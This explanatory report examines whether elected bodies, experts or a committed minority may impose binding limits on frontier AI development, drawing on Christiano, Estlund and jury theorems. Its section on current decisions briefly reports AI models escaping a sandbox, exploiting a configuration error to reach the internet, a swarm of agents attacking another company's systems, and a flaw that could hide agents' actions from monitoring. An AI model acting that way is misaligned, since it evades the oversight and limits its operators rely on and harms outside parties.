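# Democratic authority and minority rule in restricting AI development

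## What counts as a binding restriction, and who decides today

A binding restriction on AI development is a limit on building AI that a state enforces with penalties. A company's promise to hold back a model does not qualify, and neither does an agreement among companies that no court can enforce. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, which a small number of companies train. Some of the people who build these models fear that a later generation could escape human control or help users mount very large attacks. Others think the danger is slight, or that delay would do more harm than good. There are three main candidates for setting a limit: elected authorities with broad public support, experts who understand the systems better than voters do, and a minority convinced that there is no time to seek public approval.

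### Kinds of restriction

Under a licensing scheme, a developer needs permission to train or release a model, and the authority can refuse, as it can with new medicines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to this on 30 November 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), state agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, and the law would allow a model's training or use to be blocked under certain conditions.

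A pause stops the work of every developer it covers, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The best-known proposal, a 2023 open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, asked for six months. A waiting period is milder. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days between completing a frontier model and using it to build a more capable successor. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

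A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Legislators set the number above which duties begin, such as 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53 of 2025. They could also use the threshold as a cap and forbid any larger training run. Developers know roughly how much computation a run will take before they start it, so an authority can act early, whereas it can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. In two years, a model below the threshold may be able to do what only models above it can do now.

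A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, forbids a result whatever the method and has no end date. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in the US Congress for such a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Superintelligence is difficult to define for this purpose because a court would have to apply the term to a system that nobody has built yet. The terminology also became less settled on 29 September 2026, when, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, President Donald Trump directed the US government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

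Each of these restrictions depends on penalties, because a developer gains most from breaking a limit when its rivals keep to it. Suppose that five companies would all prefer a general slowdown to a race. Each would still do better commercially by carrying on while the other four waited, and each knows this about the others. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe the result, in which each company can slow only its own work and all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise. Refusing a company a licence has no effect if it may train without one. Without penalties, a pause rewards whichever company ends it first. A threshold works only if developers must report their computation truthfully, and a permanent ban has to bind companies that were founded after it passed and never agreed to it.

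What Amodei calls the "race to the top" partly answers this argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that when one company adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers press its competitors to match it. He has some evidence, since Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators and its rival OpenAI soon made the same promise. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it announced, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Amodei himself holds that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, and he does not rest his case on companies setting a good example.

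### Legitimacy and mandate

Legitimacy is what makes it permissible for a body to make and enforce a rule, whether or not the rule is the best one. Sociologists since Max Weber have also used the word for people's belief that their rulers have a right to rule, which can be measured. Propaganda can produce that belief even when the rulers have no such right. This report uses the word in the first sense.

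A rule can be legal without being legitimate. South Africa's Group Areas Act of 1950, which assigned people to residential districts by race, was valid law, but most of the population could not vote for the parliament that passed it. A legitimate rule can also be unpopular or mistaken. The British Parliament ended hanging for murder in 1965 while polls showed that most of the public wanted to keep it, and few would say that Parliament lacked the authority. The United States adopted the prohibition of alcohol in 1919 by constitutional amendment, with the required majorities, and was entitled to do so even though it repealed the amendment in 1933 as a failure. It is much harder to say whether being right about a danger can ever give someone authority by itself, and much of the dispute over AI is about that question.

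A mandate is authority that voters give, directly or through the people they elect, to act on a stated matter. It is one source of legitimacy, and it covers only that matter. For example, a legislature that votes for a duty to publish test results has not authorised anyone to stop a training run.

### Who decides at present

Today, AI companies mostly decide what restrictions to place on AI development. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company ran it. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they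 found, and resumed training on 1 October. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Outsiders took some part in this, though not in the decision. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had been running for three weeks by the time they published. This fits the general picture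 that Rosenbacke and colleagues draw, in which outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

Anthropic has also restricted itself voluntarily. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. Amodei, its chief executive, said that no safety incident caused the delay. The company also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on later ones. InfoCom notes that this is shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require of every company. It is between a sixth and a quarter as long.

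The US president could press for more but has chosen not to. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before their release, but only if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The process was also confidential, and in September advocates asked him to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown that month, Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

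What Trump offered instead was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In one page the signatories commit themselves to four layers of control:

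- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard points out that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The signatories are to work out standards in meetings among themselves. None of the four layers limits what a company may build or how quickly. The text does acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed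 by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The participants disagree about how much is left to do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Legislatures have passed binding rules, but these are mainly duties to disclose, test and report. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, or face civil penalties. Developers that comply do not need permission to train a more capable model. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one risk framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for real use. If the complaint is fair, it shows how easily a duty to publish turns into paperwork. The EU's AI Act goes further. Developers of the largest models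 must evaluate them and reduce the risks, and the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, though this power would not stop a training run in Texas.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

The appeal that Trump turned down came from the head of one of the companies in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could seize control of much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argues that an extra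 year or two of study now could greatly reduce the risk.

Each of the three steps in his plan requires government action. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and governments would require this of every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He writes that some forms of this coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree, so governments would have to support them. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

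In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In September he urged companies to set standards in parallel with the slower work of legislation, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but there he presents public deliberation as one good use of the time a slowdown would provide, not as what would authorise the slowdown.

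By November he had moved closer to proposing a law, and his second essay outlines a statute with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the speed limit on self-improvement, and a power to block training or use when a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman added that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. "Society" here could mean a legislature, a referendum or the market.

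### Two complaints about minority rule

One complaint is that a few companies impose a grave risk on everybody without asking. Sanders told a meeting in Washington in September 2026 that the public had "virtually no input" into AI and that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions, Common Dreams reported. The claim that the risk is grave also comes from inside the companies. Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Investors who read the warning can decline the shares, but nobody else has an equivalent choice. OpenAI has already had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

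A developer might reply that people in a free society need no permission to invent things, and that a less careful rival would build the same system anyway. The first point is much weaker when an activity endangers bystanders, which is why pilots need licences. The second may be a good reason to build, but it does not show that anyone has consented. Voters seem to side with Sanders. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll in which supporters of both parties wanted the public to decide rather than billionaires, although AI ranked last among the 13 issues they cared about.

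The opposite complaint is that a few worried people would impose the restriction, and that it too would harm people who never agreed to it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would mean that some people die who would otherwise have been cured.

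Several of Amodei's critics make a similar complaint. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, presents him as a chief executive who wants the government to apply his proposed rules to all his competitors. China's *Global Times* saw an attempt at a regulatory monopoly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the industry should not shape its own regulation. Karpf wants the state to have more power over the companies, noting that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires banks to admit them.

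These critics have a point about self-interest, but asking a legislature for a law is different from imposing one. Congress can refuse, and so far it has. Their complaint about minority rule applies fully to people who bypass the legislature, such as companies that privately agree on a pace for the whole industry, or saboteurs who disable a data centre. Anyone who objects that AI companies never asked the public has reason to take this complaint seriously too, because both objections appeal to the principle that people who must bear grave consequences should have a say in the decision. Such a person cannot easily justify stopping the companies without asking the public. Advocates of acting without permission rely heavily on the fact that extinction, unlike a restriction passed by a legislature, cannot be reversed.

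A reader can start assessing a proposed restriction by asking who authorised it. OpenAI authorised its own pause in September, and Congress would authorise Amodei's waiting period. The reader can then ask what evidence there is of support, which might be a vote on the restriction itself, an election, a poll, or only the proposer's confidence that people would agree if they understood. It matters as much which developers and models the rule covers, how long it lasts, and what officials may do to enforce it. Finally, the reader can ask who has the power to revoke it. OpenAI ended its own pause after 11 days, and a legislature can repeal a statute, but if a small group had halted all AI development by force, the public could not vote to lift the halt.

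## The case for requiring democratic authority

If a danger is real and a restriction would remove it, the case for requiring democratic authority must explain why the approval of a majority, most of whom know little about AI, matters morally. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and David Estlund each base their answer on what people owe to those they disagree with. Both would object to a restriction imposed without public authority even if it were the right one. Two other arguments, that large groups judge well and that people obey rules they have accepted, support only the weaker claim that democratic restrictions are likely to be better or to work better. They give no reason to require democratic authority where another method does as well.

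### Equal standing

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, summarises an argument that starts from disagreement. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A society should advance the interests of all its members equally.
2. Its members disagree about which laws would do that, and each of them tends to see the matter from the side of their own life and interests.
3. It is not enough for the law to treat people as equals in fact. They must be able to see that it does.
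4. People who disagree about the content of a law can still see whether they had an equal say in making it.
5. So when people disagree about a law that they must all live under, they should make it by a procedure that gives each of them an equal say.

Suppose a group of engineers is sure that a cap on training computation would be fair to everyone, and has the means to impose it. A patient waiting for a new drug and the founder of a small AI company would both have reason to wonder whether the engineers had given their interests proper weight. Even if they had, nobody else could confirm it without first agreeing with the engineers about the dangers of AI, and people disagree about those dangers. A vote would not show who was right, but the patient and the founder could both see that their votes counted as much as an engineer's. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff 2014)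 argues that someone who disobeys a law made in this way fails to respect the equality of the others.

Christiano thinks an equal say is especially fitting where people have roughly equal stakes. His clearest case is what he calls a common world, where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's. People's stakes in the risk of extinction are about as equal as stakes can be. Stakes in a restriction on AI development are less equal, since a company might lose most of its business and a sick person might lose years of life, while many others would hardly notice. Christiano regards a common world as sufficient for democracy to be just, but not as necessary, so uneven stakes do not refute him. But he needs some further reason for giving everyone the same say over a restriction.

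Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, doubts that unequal votes must express unequal concern. John Stuart Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes, and Britain gave them to some of its citizens for some years. Those votes might have expressed the view that graduates judge better, which is compatible with everyone's interests mattering equally. Christiano replies that people could reasonably doubt whether the supposed experts would honour their interests. According to Estlund, this confuses the suspicion that the experts will fail with the suspicion that they are biased against somebody, and only a suspicion of bias would help Christiano. Christiano's reply is stronger for AI experts than for graduates in general, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, and others have built careers on warning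 against them. A citizen could reasonably suspect either group of bias.

Random selection is a harder problem for Christiano. If only equality of influence mattered, a legislature could draw lots among the proposals, since everyone would then equally have no influence. Christiano answers that it makes no sense to want something shared equally unless more of it is also better, so equality must mean equal influence at the highest possible level. Estlund gives the counterexample of three friends who do not care which film they see. They may be happy to choose at random, yet each may insist on an equal vote if they vote, so they care about equality without wanting more influence. Christiano can still say that influence over one's government is worth having, but he then relies on something besides equality. Drawing lots to decide whether to prohibit superintelligence would be absurd mainly because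 no one's reasons would affect the result, and it is hard to explain why that matters without caring about the quality of the decision.

### Reasons that others could accept

Estlund does care about the quality of decisions, and his problem is to do so without handing power to whoever decides best. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, distinguishes legitimacy, which for him depends on the process that produced a command, from authority, the moral power to require someone to act. If a restriction on AI has authority, developers have a moral duty to comply, and if it is legitimate, the state may punish those who do not. His argument for democracy runs roughly as follows:

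1. Nobody may rule over others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept.
2. Some people know better than others what the law should be, but people with qualified points of view disagree about who those people are.
3. So their knowledge does not by itself give them authority.
4. Democratic procedures are better than chance at producing good laws, and all qualified points of view could accept that they are.
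5. No other procedure that meets the same requirement does better.
6. So laws that come from a proper democratic procedure generally have authority, even when they are mistaken.

A qualified point of view need not be correct. Estlund excludes the crazy and the vicious, such as people who believe that their race has a right to rule the others, but he includes many people who are wrong. Even if the pope knows God's will, the state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better is therefore entitled to rule, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A researcher may be right that the next generation of models has a one in five chance of escaping control. Other informed people put the chance far lower, and their doubt is neither crazy nor vicious. Even if the researcher is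 right, that does not oblige them to stop work when the researcher orders it.

Estlund must also explain why people have to obey a government they never agreed to. He argues that a refusal to consent can be void, just as consent given at gunpoint is void. Suppose a friend who has often helped you needs help clearing a garage, and asks you to work under their direction. If it would be wrong to refuse, Estlund thinks refusing does not free you from the duty to follow their instructions. He thinks it would also be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent system of jury trials, because the alternative is private vengeance. A jury's verdict binds jailers and would-be avengers even when it is mistaken, though it would not if juries were no better than chance. He argues that democratic laws bind people in the same way. On this view, someone who wrecks a data centre after the legislature has refused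 a ban resembles a vigilante who punishes a defendant the jury acquitted. Estlund grants that such authority has limits but does not try to say where they lie.

The argument is weakest where Estlund leaves open which views count as qualified. Someone who expects extinction within ten years may think that anyone in favour of faster progress is too reckless to count, and some in the industry think much the same of people who predict extinction. If each side could disqualify the other, the requirement would protect nobody. It seems to work only if very few views fail the test, so that people who are badly wrong about AI still have a claim to be governed by reasons they could accept. *Estlund on Epistocracy* raises a different difficulty, that his argument does not block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. For example, a scheme could choose citizens by lot and train them before they voted,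 without declaring any existing group wiser than the rest.

The requirement also affects how a government justifies a particular decision. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assesses whether six existing arrangements offer reasons that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. One is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Rost rates its legitimacy as strained, partly because trade secrecy prevented the Wisconsin Supreme Court from verifying the method. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the same problem would arise if an agency blocked an AI model based on secret tests. The developer and the public would have to take the agency's reasons on trust, even if it had been properly set up by law.

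### Judgement by numbers

Estlund's argument requires only that democracy do better than chance at making correct decisions. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 seems to support a much stronger claim. Suppose a majority vote decides between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly, and does so independently of the others, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

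With 1,001 voters who are each right with probability 0.55, the majority is right if at least 501 of them are. The probability of this is

P = Σ C(1001, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(1001 − k), summed from k = 501 to k = 1001,

where C(1001, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 1,001. The sum comes to about 0.999. On average about 551 voters are right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority errs only when the number falls more than three standard deviations below its average. If each voter is instead right with probability 0.45, the calculation is a mirror image, and the majority is right less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust voters unless there is already some reason to think that they do better than chance on the question before them.

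Estlund doubts that anyone can assume voters do better than chance. People who share a prejudice can easily do worse, as they have on questions about race and sex. He also points out that a very small advantage over chance is not enough, and his own example supports this more strongly than he suggests. He says that a correct majority is very likely among 1,000 people who are each right 51 per cent of the time, but the probability is only about 73 per cent. It rises to nearly 98 per cent with about 10,000 such people. A national electorate is large enough for even this small advantage to make a correct majority very likely, provided that its members judge independently.

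Voters rarely judge independently, and a little copying can ruin the result. Suppose one of the 1,001 voters, who are each right 55 per cent of the time, is a popular commentator. Each of the others has a one in five chance of copying the commentator's vote, and otherwise judges alone. When the commentator is wrong, each of the others is right only 44 per cent of the time, so the majority is almost always wrong too. When the commentator is right, so is the majority. The majority is therefore right about 55 per cent of the time, no better than the commentator alone. In a very large electorate, the same would happen if slightly more than one voter in eleven copied.

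Voters can also share an error without copying anyone, because they have all seen the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that people in courtrooms and on many expert panels normally share the same evidence. Suppose the public evidence about AI is sound four times in five, and each voter is then right 60 per cent of the time. When it misleads, each voter is right only 35 per cent of the time. Each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time on average, but the majority is now right about 80 per cent of the time, and adding a million voters would not improve on that.

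Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a basic tension between the independence and the competence of voters. AI illustrates this tension, because most people who learn enough about frontier models to have a view learn it from the same few researchers and executives, and legislators hear from many of the same witnesses. The choice also has more than two options, since a legislature might prefer a licence to a pause or a pause to a ban. It partly depends on how much delay to medical progress people would accept for a given reduction in risk, and there may be no correct answer to that question for a majority to discover. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, finds "fatal obstacles" to applying the jury theorem to democracy and relies on discussion instead, because people who exchange reasons can correct one another. This seems right, but the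 claim is modest, and discussion also makes voters less independent.

### Obedience, durability and correction

The practical argument is that a restriction works only if developers and officials mostly comply voluntarily, the next government keeps it, and someone can correct its mistakes. People are more willing to comply with rules whose source they accept, and democratic procedures tend to win that acceptance, so a restriction with broad consent should work better than one without it.

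To support the claim about compliance, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites the legal psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people comply not only because they gain from the outcome but also because they regard an authority and its procedures as proper. Abiri also cites social media companies, which created internal appeals, and in Meta's case a court-like Oversight Board, without settling why a company should make the rules at all. But Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean people's belief that an authority is proper. Propaganda can also produce that belief, so this argument could at most support democracy as the most reliable way to secure obedience.

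American history provides evidence on both sides. Prohibition began with broad consent, but millions of people drank anyway, though voters and legislators were later able to undo the mistake. A cap on frontier training should be easier to enforce, because it would apply to a few companies with very large data centres and would not forbid a popular habit. How long a rule lasts depends a good deal on its form. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used an executive order to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Repealing a statute would have required a vote of Congress. The example is better evidence for legislation than for broad consent, because a narrow majority can pass a statute and a popular president can issue an order.

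The most convincing part of the practical argument is that democratic rules can be corrected. Nobody knows today which compute threshold would be right in three years. A legislature that must face voters has a reason to revisit a harmful rule, and the people it harms have a recognised way to complain. This process can correct a mistaken restriction, but not a decision to let a model be built if the model then does irreversible damage.

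### Who must prove what

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). AI Safety Newsletter later put the number of signatories at more than 50,000.

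Both conditions are for lifting the prohibition, and the sentence does not cover who would impose one or what that would take. If four in five voters wanted superintelligence but scientists were still divided, the prohibition would stay, so scientists would have a veto over the majority. In an ordinary statute this veto would have little force, because a later legislature could repeal the whole law. To bind later majorities, the drafters would need something like a constitutional amendment. "Buy-in" is also vague, and could mean a referendum result or merely the absence of much protest.

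Even the signatories differ over what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, says in Hardin's collection of comments that the statement is not a ban "in the usual sense" but only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi explains signing it as a way to make widely known how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, without asking for a particular policy. These are reasonable uses of a petition, but they mean that someone who agrees with the statement has not agreed to any particular penalty or definition of what would be illegal.

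Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the burden of proof should fall on companies. In a debate published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he argued that rejecting the Statement means letting companies build superintelligence without a consensus that it is safe or any sign that people want it. Makers of drugs and aircraft have to satisfy independent experts first. His opponent Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, replied that no company can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators mostly check parts and procedures without demanding proof that a plane will never crash. Ball also fears that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover very useful systems, such as one that solved the open problems of mathematics. He said researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building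 at least large parts of it, so a ban would give one specially approved group a monopoly on the work.

Tegmark answered that a law could avoid defining superintelligence by listing the harms that society will not accept and requiring companies to show that their systems are unlikely to cause them. This addresses Ball's worry about definitions better than his worry about monopoly, and as Ball noted, it turns the proposed ban into a licensing scheme.

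Tegmark's favourite example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He put the number of American victims at over 100,000, which is far too high. About 10,000 children were affected worldwide, and very few were American, because the US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. The true history supports his case better than his figure does. The agency could make the company prove the drug was safe because Congress had passed a law in 1938 requiring such proof.

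A developer may therefore have to prove that a system is safe, but the people who want that requirement still have to win authority for it. The prohibition in the Statement would need this authority when it was imposed as well as when it was lifted, because it would threaten people with punishment from its first day. Estlund's reply to Christiano about hiring laws supports this point. Christiano imagines that Julie wants a law requiring employers to hire strictly on qualifications. If her opponents block it, he says, she must live under terms she rejects, just as they would if she won. Estlund answers that the law would coerce employers, whereas its absence coerces nobody. By the same reasoning, a ban on superintelligence needs a justification that the lack of a ban does not.

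This reasoning is incomplete for AI, because Julie's opponents do not expose her to a risk of death. If companies build superintelligence, everybody bears that risk, even though the state coerces nobody. A signatory of the Statement argues in *The Perpetual Technological Cage* that without a global consensus the gains would not even be shared. This gives voters a strong reason to make prohibition the default and require companies to earn an exemption, but it does not authorise the signatories to make that choice for voters. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions in advance. Public acceptance of in vitro fertilisation, for example, grew largely after healthy children had been born. Voters asked to approve the Statement's terms should know that the prohibition might never end.

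### Loose uses of "democratic"

Companies and campaigners both use "democratic" to describe things that give the public no power over restrictions on AI. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) note that "democratization" in the AI industry often means only that a product is open and easy to get. A company that releases a model for anyone to download spreads the use of AI without giving anyone outside the company a say in whether to release it.

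Ovadya and colleagues reserve the word "democratic" for collective decisions in which the participants are in some sense equals at an essential stage. They rank arrangements by how much power the organisers give up. At the bottom, a company or government decides alone. One step up, it consults the public and interprets the answer as it likes. Further up, the public's decision takes effect unless the organiser vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand, and above that the organiser has no veto. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. It trained a research model on the results and used one of the clauses in a model it released. The exercise influenced the company but gave the participants no power to stop anything.

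Campaigners stretch the word "mandate" in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults as signalling "a clear mandate" for caution. Tegmark's claim that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence comes from the same survey, in which 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible. Not all of the other 95 per cent wanted a restriction, and 12 per cent of the sample opposed strong regulation. A survey can give legislators a reason to act, but it cannot give anyone authority they did not already have.

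### Individual rights and the outvoted minority

A majority with real authority may still use it to violate people's rights. Opponents of a ban can point to freedom of inquiry, since training a large model is partly an experiment, and to property, since a ban would stop companies from using machines they own. Christiano accepts that rights limit democracy, and he derives those limits from equality, the same principle he uses to justify democracy. According to Ten's summary of Christiano's book in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, equality requires freedom of conscience, private pursuits, association and expression, together with an economic minimum. When a legislature knowingly violates the core of these rights, it no longer treats citizens publicly as equals, and its decision loses the authority that was based on equality.

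Christiano thinks that even a small violation of a right, if it is clear, deprives a law of authority. A law that barred one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two would have none. His critic Corey Brettschneider holds that a democratic decision always keeps some weight, which a court must balance against the right. Christiano objects that balancing would give the wrong answer here, because it is hard to see how one person's vote in one election could outweigh the will of a whole legislature. He would let judges strike down such laws only where they reliably both identify real violations and leave other laws alone, and he is not sure that American courts do.

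On this account, a ban on publishing research about superintelligence, or on arguing that someone should build it, would violate a core right. A cap on very large training runs is more like the rules for experiments with dangerous pathogens, which limit what scientists may do in a laboratory but leave them free to think and write. The objection becomes stronger if the cap has to be lowered. As developers learn to get more from less computation, an effective cap might eventually cover university laboratories or personal computers, and officials might have to monitor private work to enforce it. That would threaten the freedom of private pursuits in a way that inspecting a few industrial data centres does not.

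Christiano's list does not include property, and a libertarian will think that a serious omission. But legislatures already restrict how owners use land, cars and chemicals, and few theories of property include a right to put strangers in grave danger. People disagree about whether AI does put strangers in grave danger, and a libertarian who denies it still needs some way to settle the matter with neighbours who disagree. Confiscating chips, unlike limiting their use, would call for compensation.

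Opponents of a ban who lose the vote may see themselves as a minority whom a frightened majority has deprived of their work, or of a cure. Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality*, holds that democratic authority weakens where there are persistent minorities, groups that lose again and again. Losing one vote does not make a group a persistent minority, and AI companies that can negotiate an accord with the president are unlikely to be one. Patients have much less influence, and a legislature that ignored their evidence would treat them badly. They are owed a hearing before the vote and a realistic chance to reopen the question afterwards, but not a veto. Estlund argues that an unjust tax still binds a taxpayer whose objections were poorly answered in a proper debate, provided that it leaves the taxpayer a decent life. A patient who dies because a treatment was delayed loses much more,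 and it is less clear that Estlund's argument covers that case.

Supporters of a ban must accept losing a vote on the same terms as its opponents. If Congress rejects a restriction after a fair debate, supporters may campaign for another vote, and AI companies may lawfully continue their work. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wants any force used to impose a ban to be lawful and used only by states.

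### When voters choose the dangerous course

A fair procedure may still produce a disastrous decision. Critics of democracy often say that voters are too ignorant and selfish to do better. Estlund replies that parents also do badly in quizzes about raising children, yet may still raise them well. When he asks his students, they say that most people vote selfishly, but nearly all say that they themselves vote for the common good. A show of hands in a classroom is weak evidence. His more important reply is that a moral standard for voters can be correct even if they are likely to fall short of it.

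That reply does not deal with extinction. A jury's mistakes are bearable because each harms a limited number of people and the jury system can still be improved afterward. If voters wrongly allowed an AI system that killed everyone, no later vote could correct the error. This is the best reason to doubt that democratic authority covers every decision about AI. It does not show who should decide instead, because a small group can also make a fatal mistake, and can do so without persuading anyone first.

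In the United States, the electorate does not currently seem to be the main obstacle to caution. In a Future of Life Institute survey, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for that result, so the exact figure deserves some suspicion. Still, the president and Congress have declined to impose a binding limit on development. When the institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first, narrowly ahead of national government agencies. A public that chooses to rely on experts in this way can later change its mind, whereas under what the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship, a better-qualified few would rule whether or not the public had chosen them.

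## Whether experts should decide instead

One can argue for letting experts set the limits on AI without holding voters in contempt. Whether a company can contain a model and how much more capable the next one will be are technical questions, and people who cannot follow the tests have no good way to judge the answers. They also have little reason to spend a month studying AI safety, since a single vote almost never changes an election. Legislatures are slow, which is why Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard. These weaknesses are tolerable when a later vote can correct a mistake, but when it cannot, it seems reckless to leave the decision to the people who are more likely to make one.

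Democracies already rely on experts for important decisions. Central bankers set interest rates and medical regulators decide which drugs doctors may prescribe, and few people want a vote on either. But these experts get their powers from statutes that a legislature can amend, whereas under guardianship the experts' power would not depend on a statute. Estlund objects that knowing better does not give anyone the authority to rule. Robert Dahl raised the prior question of whether experts do know better.

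### What guardians would have to know

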